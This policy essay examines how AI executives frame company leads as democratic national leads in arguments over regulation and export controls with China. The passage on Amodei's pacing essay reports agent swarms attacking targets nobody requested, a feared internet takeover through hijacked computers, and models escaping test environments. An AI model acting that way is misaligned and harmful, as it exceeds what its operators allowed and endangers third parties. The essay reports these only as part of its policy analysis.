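# How AI executives turn their company's lead into a democratic nation's lead when they argue about regulation

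## The argument and the rules it is used against

Since about 2024, the heads of American AI companies have often argued that the United States, or the democracies as a group, must stay ahead of China in AI, and that rules which slow American companies put this lead at risk. OpenAI made this argument on 13 March 2025 in its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan. In them Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, counted the AI laws that individual American states were trying to pass among China's strategic advantages. He called this "regulatory arbitrage", which means profiting from the difference between two sets of rules. He reasoned that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the cost of complying could "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". In return for voluntary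 cooperation with the federal government, he wanted relief from the 781 state AI bills he had counted so far that year. He did not estimate how long any of these bills would delay an American model.

The argument moves between two kinds of lead. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Its company lead is its distance from its nearest rival, at home or abroad. The national lead is the distance between a country's best developer and the best developer of a rival country. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI loses its company lead, but the national lead of the United States does not shrink. The company-to-country step is the move from "our company must lead" to "our country, or the democracies, must lead". Lehane took that step in his passage on state laws when he described harm to the nation from bills that would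 bind OpenAI and its American competitors. He also used a national-security framing, which means presenting a policy question as one of defence against a hostile state.

Domestic rules are the state and federal laws that bind AI developers at home, for example by requiring them to test models, disclose information, pay for harm or respect copyright. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lehane asked for it, and conceded in a footnote that it would take an act of Congress. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad. They affect the rival directly, and much of their cost falls on the American firms that lose sales. A company can therefore invoke China against one set of rules and in favour of another.

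Open-weight models and distillation are two ways for a follower to catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall them after publishing them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

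### From 2017 to 2023

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. That year Sam Altman, a co-founder and now chief executive of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for a system that can match people at most intellectual work, and the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace, so he was using the argument to seek a subsidy, not to oppose regulation. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though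 that official is unnamed and Transformer takes the episode from The New Yorker.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), raised the issue of Chinese competition before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on some 87 million of the site's users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Zuckerberg offered three principles: plain explanations of what companies do with data, full control for users, and room for innovation. On the third, he said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features like face recognition, but that Americans must still be free to innovate in such areas "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Senator Dan Sullivan later asked whether Facebook was too powerful. According to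 *Senator Sullivan* (2018), from the senator's office, Zuckerberg replied that most of the site's two billion users lived abroad, that Americans should be proud of this, and that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat".

Zuckerberg had prepared the second answer. Press photographs of his notes, described in Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, show this line for the question of breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Quartz also noted that Zuckerberg had recently courted Beijing by lecturing in Mandarin and, reportedly, working on software that would have made it easier to censor content by region. One fact supported him on face recognition, since China had three billion-dollar companies that did nothing else and the United States had none. But Quartz attributed the difference largely to the Chinese government, which backed the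 technology and openly used it for public surveillance. If that is right, looser American privacy rules would not have closed the gap.

In the 2018 hearing, Zuckerberg also told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would extend the European Union's new privacy controls around the world, including the special ones for face recognition, whatever Congress did, so his testimony was not a plain refusal of regulation. He used the China argument more narrowly, against limits on particular features and against a breakup. He was still using it in July 2020, when Zuckerberg (2020) told a House antitrust panel that Facebook was "a proudly American company". He described democracy, competition and free expression as values on which the American economy was built, warned that they might not win out, and pointed to China's building of its own version of the internet. In that passage he moved from the company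 to the country, turning a question about one firm's market power into a question about whose values will prevail.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence started from much the same premise but drew a different conclusion from it. Congress created the commission in a 2018 defence bill. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members. According to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, the members included heads of technology companies, national-security professionals and academics. The commissioners wrote in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of their March 2021 final report, that most indexes still put the United States ahead, but that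 the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of overtaking within a decade.

The commissioners wanted the government to do more, through a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, a national technology strategy, and a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies. They warned that cutting all research and commercial ties could be costly for Americans, and recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors. The chapter does not propose relief from domestic rules. The industry still stood to gain from the wider report, which called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers, according to Transformer, which describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". But the commissioners also called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration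 imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the argument against AI regulation in general in an essay on the risks of AI, which his firm published in June 2023. He rejected four common fears, that AI would kill people, ruin society, end employment or deepen inequality. He accepted a fifth, that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it, but he thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could handle it. He called another risk the scariest: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He proposed pushing AI into the economy and society as fast as possible, on the model of Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

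The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises Andreessen's plan as letting big companies and startups build aggressively without government interference. The plan ended with the words "We win, they lose", which Fortune (2023) quoted. Andreessen also suspected the largest developers of using talk of AI risk to obtain a government-protected cartel. Altman was then recommending a licensing regime for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Andreessen had a stake of his own, which he disclosed at the end of the essay, where he says his firm is pleased to back as many AI engineers as it can.

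A month later, Andreessen said on a podcast that he could have two conversations with the same person in Washington, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. In one, the American government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. In the other, once he had raised China's plans for AI, the official agreed that "we need American technology companies to succeed". Andreessen is an interested party describing his own lobbying, but the account hardly helps his case, and others in Washington have noticed the same thing. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an "open secret" in the capital that attaching the word China to anything will get it done.

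### Two readings and what each predicts

By the end of 2023, people had used the same premise to argue for a subsidy, against a breakup, for a larger role for government and for a smaller one. That range proves little by itself, because different people were making the argument and they wanted different things. The argument can be read in two ways, which imply different behaviour by the companies that use it.

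On the shield reading, companies use the China argument mainly to protect themselves from rules they dislike. Transformer states this view when it calls beating China "a reliable weapon against AI regulation", though it grants that some who make the argument are true believers with legitimate concerns. If this reading is correct, a company will cite China in support of whatever it wants, including requests that have little to do with the speed of AI development. It will have no particular reason to work out how much delay a rule would cause, since a vague threat is enough and a small estimate would weaken the argument. And it should show less concern for the national lead when protecting that lead would reduce its revenue, for instance by requiring it to give up sales in China.

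On the strengthening reading, rivalry with China adds a real reason to oppose some domestic rules, but not all of them. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and a rule delays them by d months. If Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead falls to L − d. If the lead is eight months, a two-week delay removes little of it, while a six-month delay removes most of it. Someone who opposed rules for this reason would focus on those with a large d, and would either accept the others or oppose them on other grounds. They would also want to know whether Chinese developers do carry on as before. If part of Chinese progress comes from distilling American models or building on published American work, a delay in America slows China too, and the lead shrinks by less than d. The same concern should also make companies willing to accept expensive security duties, such as protecting model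 weights from theft, because a stolen model can eliminate a lead faster than any disclosure law.

None of these signs is decisive. A sincere company may give no estimate of delay because nobody knows how to make a good one, and lobbyists will use a sound argument to support everything they want as readily as a bad one. Accepting a costly duty doesn't always show good faith either, because a security duty may benefit a large company if startups can't afford to comply. In 2018, Senator Sullivan suggested to Zuckerberg that the Dodd-Frank banking law, aimed at big banks, had strengthened them and held back small ones, and Zuckerberg agreed that regulation can entrench the companies already winning. A company's willingness to give up something it would rather keep is more telling. Both readings can be true of the same company in different disputes, which is a reason to judge the argument one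 rule at a time.

The readings concern the argument's purpose, not whether it is correct, and a self-interested speaker can be right. Altman's story of a Chinese AGI project may have been a sales pitch, as the official thought, but that doesn't settle whether the project existed. To show that a rule is a mistake because of China, someone has to establish that the national lead matters, that the rule would shorten it appreciably, and that this loss outweighs whatever the rule protects against. The same evidence would support or undermine these claims whether a chief executive or a disinterested professor made them.

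An exchange between two bloggers separates the questions better than most. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander accepts that regulation trades off against progress, and that anyone who expects superintelligence should care a great deal about the free world reaching it first. He still concludes that the effect of safety rules on the race is "too small to matter", so small that it could run in either direction. Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He concedes that critics of safety rules sometimes argue in bad faith, such as when they claim that beating China requires selling it the best Nvidia chips. But he still disagrees on the substance. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a record of redirecting capital very fast once it sees a strategic opportunity, so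 its present lack of interest in AGI is a poor guide to what it will do later.

A speaker's motive matters when the speaker asks to be believed, but not when the speaker gives reasons that others can check. Lehane wrote that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements which "may" harm competitiveness. The best evidence on that point is the staff, money and weeks of delay that compliance would require of OpenAI, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. Because the company stands to gain from the conclusion and left the figures out, outsiders have little reason to take its word. The same test applies to critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, a developer that favours strict chip controls, and also paid for two of the research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China. Those ties are relevant when Transformer's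 writer characterises people's motives, but not when the writer quotes a document that anyone can read.

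## What executives have written and said since 2024

### Altman's "no third option"

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, Sam Altman described two possible futures for who controls AI. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits. In the other, nations or movements "that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quotes his conclusion, "There is no third option", and his warning that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and "ultimately overtake us".

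"Us" in that sentence is the United States. Altman also said America was ahead because its political system had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics" to research and build. By this reasoning, the national lead consists largely of what American companies have made, so helping them is a way to defend democracy. He said "the nations and technologists who have a lead" were responsible for choosing between the two futures. OpenAI was one of the leading technologists, so the phrase makes its position in the market hard to distinguish from America's position in the world.

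Altman asked for stronger security measures to protect the lead, far more infrastructure (from data centres to power plants), a "commercial diplomacy policy" to settle export controls and foreign investment rules, and new international arrangements for setting norms, perhaps modelled on the organisation that manages internet domain names. He also suggested a fund to help countries that accept democratic AI protocols expand their computing capacity. American companies could expect to build and sell much of this. But he did not ask for relief from domestic rules. The op-ed is closer to his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials, when he was seeking government money, than to Lehane's request for preemption eight months later.

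Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion". Bade said every emerging technology industry tells the government that it is essential to American power and therefore deserves a subsidy. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noted that Altman had not mentioned the industry's electricity use or its effect on the climate. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI, when OpenAI had itself taken data from the people who created it. GZERO Media thought Altman was generally implying that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman's four requests do not go that far, although he had dropped the licensing regime he was recommending a year earlier.

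### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, set out a fuller strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, science and poverty, but in the section on peace and government he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use its lead to achieve military superiority and to attract more countries by sharing AI's benefits with those that joined. As more did, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off joining than continuing to compete.

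Amodei's plan gives the lead to a group of states from the start, so he did not need to argue that a company's lead is also a country's. He still assumed it, since the coalition's advantage would in practice consist of models made by Anthropic and a handful of competitors. The main policy that followed was export control, which costs Anthropic little because it buys chips and does not sell them. But the plan to build quickly conflicts with any domestic rule that slows a developer down, and Amodei returned to that conflict several times.

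Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that it was flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it was against America's own security interests. If the United States and China race to AGI, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country builds it first will lose control of it and both will suffer. He wants both countries to hold off on AGI and develop AI tools that people can control.

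The disagreement is more about engineering than about China. The entente makes sense if developers will know how to control AGI by the time they can build it, because being first would then be a considerable advantage. Otherwise, being first has no value, and a faster coalition only makes the disaster happen sooner.

### January and February 2025

On 6 January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, presented the strategy to the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They wrote that legislators in both parties already accepted that America must lead in AI to preserve national security, and that Trump could secure a historic advantage "for the U.S. and the free world". They expected AI from frontier labs to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and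 engineering by 2027. In their argument, the advantage belongs to the country, and the AI that makes it valuable comes from companies like Anthropic.

Two weeks later, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for several competing leading developers and also worked for the Defense Department. The company stood to gain from a larger national effort whichever developer was ahead, so Wang had little reason to argue for any one company's lead. His sentence doesn't mention a policy, but anyone who accepts the word "war" will find it harder to ask how many weeks of delay a particular rule would cause.

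That same month the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it had trained cheaply, and shares in American technology companies fell. Amodei responded with an essay defending export controls, and explained his reasoning at more length in an interview with Jordan Schneider, the host of *ChinaTalk*, published on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Schneider asked how someone who had warned for years about racing had come to favour the controls. Amodei said that he most feared a neck-and-neck race, because neither side would have any reason to hold back. He also brought up American bills to measure and restrict AI's risks, and said the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct".

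Amodei accepted the premise that others were using against safety laws, but he used it differently. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. If export controls gave America a two-year lead, it might use six months of it to make its systems safe and still be ahead. Lehane's proposals amount to keeping the delay from regulation short, whereas Amodei wanted to lengthen the lead so that the country could accept a longer delay. He called this a guess and said it might prove futile.

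Amodei also separated the race among American developers from the race between the United States and China, which people tend to merge when they treat a company's lead as the country's. American developers have what he called a coordination mechanism, because Congress can pass one law that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI all have to follow. He saw only "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China, with room for progress at the margin. This distinction weakens one common complaint about domestic rules, since a rule that binds every American frontier developer equally need not make any of them fall behind the others. Such a rule can still reduce the country's lead over China, and someone who objects on national security grounds has to show that it would.

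Anthropic kept to this position for the rest of 2025. After the Paris AI summit in February, it said the need for democracies to keep the lead deserved more urgency, as did AI's risks and its effects on the economy. In June, co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee that without strong controls, the infrastructure for training frontier models could move abroad, as solar panels and batteries had, and warned against making "the mistake again with AI" (Clark, 2025). In December, Tarun Chhabra, who oversees the company's national security policy, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

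### Altman before the Senate, 2023 and 2025

Altman came to favour lighter domestic rules. On 16 May 2023 he had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. On 8 May 2025, two months after OpenAI sent its proposals to the White House, Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him at a hearing on winning the AI race what a European-style system of prior approval would do to America's chances against China. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework, because complying with fifty sets of state rules would "slow us down". According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, he has also told lawmakers that the government should fund safety testing instead of making developers seek approval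 for their models.

Only companies have to comply with such rules, so "us" must mean OpenAI and its American competitors. But at a hearing about a national race, delaying them counted as delaying the United States.

By 2025, Altman had moved from asking for a licence requirement to warning against approval requirements. The two positions are not flatly contradictory, because a licence for only the most capable systems is narrower than a general approval regime, and one could support the first and reject the second. But Altman did not do that in 2025.

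One possible explanation is competition from China, since DeepSeek had just shown that the American lead was smaller than many people assumed. Another is the change of administration in Washington, since the new one disliked AI regulation and the previous one had been more open to it. Both explanations are consistent with OpenAI's interests. An estimate of how many months licensing would delay an American developer would help to distinguish between them.

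### Amodei's turn to binding rules

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on AI's dangers. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei already considered AI an existential risk but thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop its development, because autocracies would continue without restraint if democracies slowed down. On that view, democracies can slow down only if they are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead, the condition he had described to ChinaTalk.

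A reviewer in Current Affairs found Amodei's view of international relations, in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, "shockingly simplistic". Amodei himself supplies AI to an American military under a president the reviewer called an "unhinged imperialist billionaire". The reviewer has a good point, because a lead for "the democracies" is, in practice, largely a lead for whoever governs the United States at the time. Amodei addressed this later in the year, when he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to analyse it.

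On 14 May Anthropic published its own policy paper, *2028* (2026), which imagines two versions of the year 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, because Washington has failed to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation. In the paper, the outcome depends almost entirely on what American policymakers do about chips and model access. Anthropic asked them to close the loopholes in export controls, make it clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and promote exports of American AI.

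Anthropic uses "we" in two senses in this paper. It means the company in "We support policies", but it means Americans or their government when the paper says "we" "have let the CCP's AI efforts trail closely". The heading over the request about distillation, "Defend our innovations", fits both senses, since the models that Chinese developers copy belong to Anthropic and its competitors, and a law against copying would protect both their property and the national lead. In the paper's good scenario, the few labs that lead at the frontier are all American.

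The paper also argues the opposite of what Lehane had argued for OpenAI, which was that rules would make America lose its lead. If Chinese developers are close behind, Anthropic wrote, American companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may be reluctant to pass safety rules "for fear of falling behind". But by Anthropic's own estimate, American models were then at least several months ahead, not 12 to 24 months, and a government that followed this reasoning strictly might put off regulating while it waited for a larger lead that never arrived.

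In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. He did not say how long the testing would take, which matters a great deal if the lead is only months.

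The same essay ends with the democratic lead. Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He again proposed a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, but this time the members would also adopt the essay's domestic policies, including the testing rules. He thought coordination would make those rules more effective and less of a burden on industry. Altman's testimony had treated domestic rules as a disadvantage for America in the race, whereas Amodei's essay treats them as part of what the leading coalition has in common.

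The Decoder described Amodei's plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei would probably accept part of that description, since he wrote of containing and outcompeting repressive regimes, but he also hoped the whole world would eventually join.

### Spreading American AI or denying China chips

In July 2026 The Next Web reported that Altman was renewing his "democratic AI" pitch, and compared it with Amodei's. The argument it attributes to Altman is largely the one he made in his 2024 op-ed and later testimony. Both men see the same threat, but Altman would lead by spreading American AI, and Amodei by keeping the most powerful chips away from China. Altman wants more data centres and power, clearer investment rules, and American systems in allied countries before Chinese ones arrive. OpenAI could point to the open-weight models it had released in August 2025.

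Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, applies the idea of spreading to chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider put to Amodei Nvidia's argument that the fewer chips America sells to China, the more customers Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, will have. Amodei replied that over 10 to 15 years this was probably right and China would catch up. But he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030, and he thought Huawei was unlikely to match American chips that soon. Both men could be right about their own time frame. Whether to sell the chips would then depend on when AI becomes decisive, which Amodei expects much sooner than most people do.

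The two versions partly overlap. Altman's commercial diplomacy included export controls, and Anthropic's May paper included promoting American exports. But a month later, Amodei criticised the "common instinct" to treat AI as an instrument of trade policy and to spread the American technology stack around the world. The sharpest disagreement is between Amodei and Huang, over selling advanced chips to China.

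Each man recommends what suits his business. Huang sells chips. The Next Web observed that the friendly states in Altman's plan are also "a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market", and that Anthropic gains when scarce hardware limits frontier development to a few companies. But Anthropic has also given up some business. Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 it had refused to serve companies majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies are based. Huang and Amodei also disagree about facts, mainly how much the controls slow Chinese developers and how soon China can replace the chips it cannot buy.

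### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

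Amodei's plan had three parts. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law was an obstacle. And democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Parekh (2026) summarises the details in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Amodei wanted regulation that covered every American frontier lab, so that no company fell behind by slowing down. He favoured checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For instance, a model able to break out of its closed test environments would need certified safety properties before release. Of the possible agreements with Beijing, he thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, a treaty limiting recursive self-improvement just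 about possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

Amodei uses the China argument to limit any slowdown. In the central passage, quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, he says democracies can slow down (d) only by as much as American companies lead the Chinese Communist Party's projects (L). "If we slow down by more than this amount", he wrote, those projects will pull ahead. "We" means American developers as a group. To allow a longer slowdown, he again wanted to enlarge L by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of model weights. As Parekh put it, "the safety agenda and the export-control agenda are now the same agenda".

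Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He names both the company's lead and the country's, but they need different protection. Denying chips to China protects the national lead. A rule that slows every American developer equally would tend to keep them in their current order, and Anthropic was at the front.

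That suspicion is the main theme of *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that he would revise them if they ever hindered the company. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also doubted the evaluators. Bank supervisors, he wrote, have power because the government requires them. He predicted that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as their neighbours at Anthropic will end up applying for jobs there, and that if the industry pays them well instead, they will resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

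Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in the September essay he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. The worry about the evaluators' independence is harder to answer, because a legal mandate would let them stay whether or not Anthropic wanted them but would not by itself settle who pays them or where they work next.

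Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, challenged the geopolitical argument in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he called Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would let the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies" "an incomplete link chain". Different countries may lead in model benchmarks, robotics, manufacturing and cyber defence, and drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as a good model. He also thought it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control while assuming that China could control its own AI and use it as a weapon. And he cited a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to reach AGI, so an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

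Anthropic had answered part of this in its May paper. It divided the competition into model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, and conceded that China could make up for weaker models with faster adoption. It ranked intelligence first because it expected capable models to drive the rest. Amodei's claim about military domination also partly covers Bauschard's point about control, since Amodei warned both that Chinese projects might fail to control their systems and that they might succeed and use them. But his example of AI-driven drones leaves out most of the steps that Bauschard lists between a lead of months in models and military domination.

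Shultz objected that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. In May, Anthropic had offered some evidence about Chinese developers' practices, including a count showing that only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluations. It had also acknowledged that a growing number of Chinese researchers are worried. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued instead that slowing down at all would help Beijing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, granted that the proposal might be sincere but noted that the extra time would also help the leading labs strategically.

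The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly that they supported pacing, according to Parekh, while Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Sixteen months after using the word "disastrous" in 2025, Altman was backing a proposal for the industry to slow itself down, with government support.

### The second pacing essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A qualified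 agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's training or its use inside the company, whereas the June proposal had covered only deployment.

Karpf charges that Anthropic asks only for rules it already follows. That was roughly true of the evaluators, whom Anthropic had invited in before it asked for a law. It is less true of the waiting period, since Anthropic itself adopted one of only 14 days, as an experiment.

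Amodei is also more open about the company lead in the new essay. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A few lines later he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is arguing in the same passage for Anthropic to lead the industry and for the democracies to lead the world, but these are separate arguments, because the democracies could stay ahead of China with Anthropic in third place. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is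 behind.

Amodei's position on domestic rules now differed greatly from OpenAI's position of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm. Amodei answered the objection about China by saying that America has other ways of holding China back, that it must weigh the race against safety, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He backed three bills to tighten chip controls.

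Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with all of that but objected to the overall strategy. He wrote that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. If the safety practices at "the top" are inadequate, as he believes, the strategy is not worth its risks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, accepts Amodei's limit on slowing down but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, no domestic rule within that limit could make the risk that small, even with a lead of 12 to 24 months. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.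 If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Anthropic argued in May that safety talks with China go best when America is far ahead. But a large American lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

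## What companies asked for in the name of beating China

A company that answers a government request for comments has to name the measures it wants, which an executive writing an essay about the democracies' lead need not do. Readers can then check which of those measures the China argument supports. The best chance to check came in February 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its national AI plan. OpenAI answered on 13 March with the proposals in which Lehane complained about state laws. Google answered the same day, and Anthropic had done so a week earlier. These three filings are a tiny sample of the 10,068 comments published by NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that collected them, but they come from leading frontier developers writing to the same officials about the same question.

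### OpenAI's five requests

Lehane sent a five-page covering letter and ten pages of proposals. The words China, Chinese, PRC (People's Republic of China) and CCP (Chinese Communist Party) appear 36 times, with 19 in the letter and the rest in the chapters on exports (ten), copyright (four), infrastructure (two) and state laws (one). They don't appear in the chapter on government purchasing. More than half the mentions are therefore in the letter, the part a busy official is most likely to read. Only the letter gives China as a reason for the proposals on state laws and government purchasing.

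He wrote in the letter that he wanted to neutralise any benefit China might gain from American companies having to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". The chapter itself mentions China only as a source of economic espionage, and he wanted the government to share classified intelligence with companies to guard against it. In exchange for relief from state laws, companies would keep the Commerce Department informed about AI's risks and capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that took part would get protection from liability, easier routes to government contracts and confidentiality for what they shared. The figure of 781 bills covers every AI-related bill introduced in the states that year, but he described preempting only state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047.

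Even without competition from China, OpenAI would want protection from liability and one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules, because any company would benefit from both.

Lehane made his most drastic argument about copyright. If Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies lose fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people copy protected works without permission for some purposes. He wanted the government to defend fair use, to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, and to weigh in on lawsuits where it saw a principle at risk. OpenAI was a defendant in some of those lawsuits and would have wanted to win them regardless of China.

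Lehane's reason still has some merit, because a rule that denied American developers material that their Chinese rivals were using would be a handicap. But he didn't mention that developers could pay for the material. Licensing would take money and time, and he estimated neither, but developers would still have access. He also complained that the CCP treats violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and then used China's disregard for copyright as a reason for American law not to restrict training. He would answer that training is fair use and so violates nothing, but the courts were still deciding whether it is.

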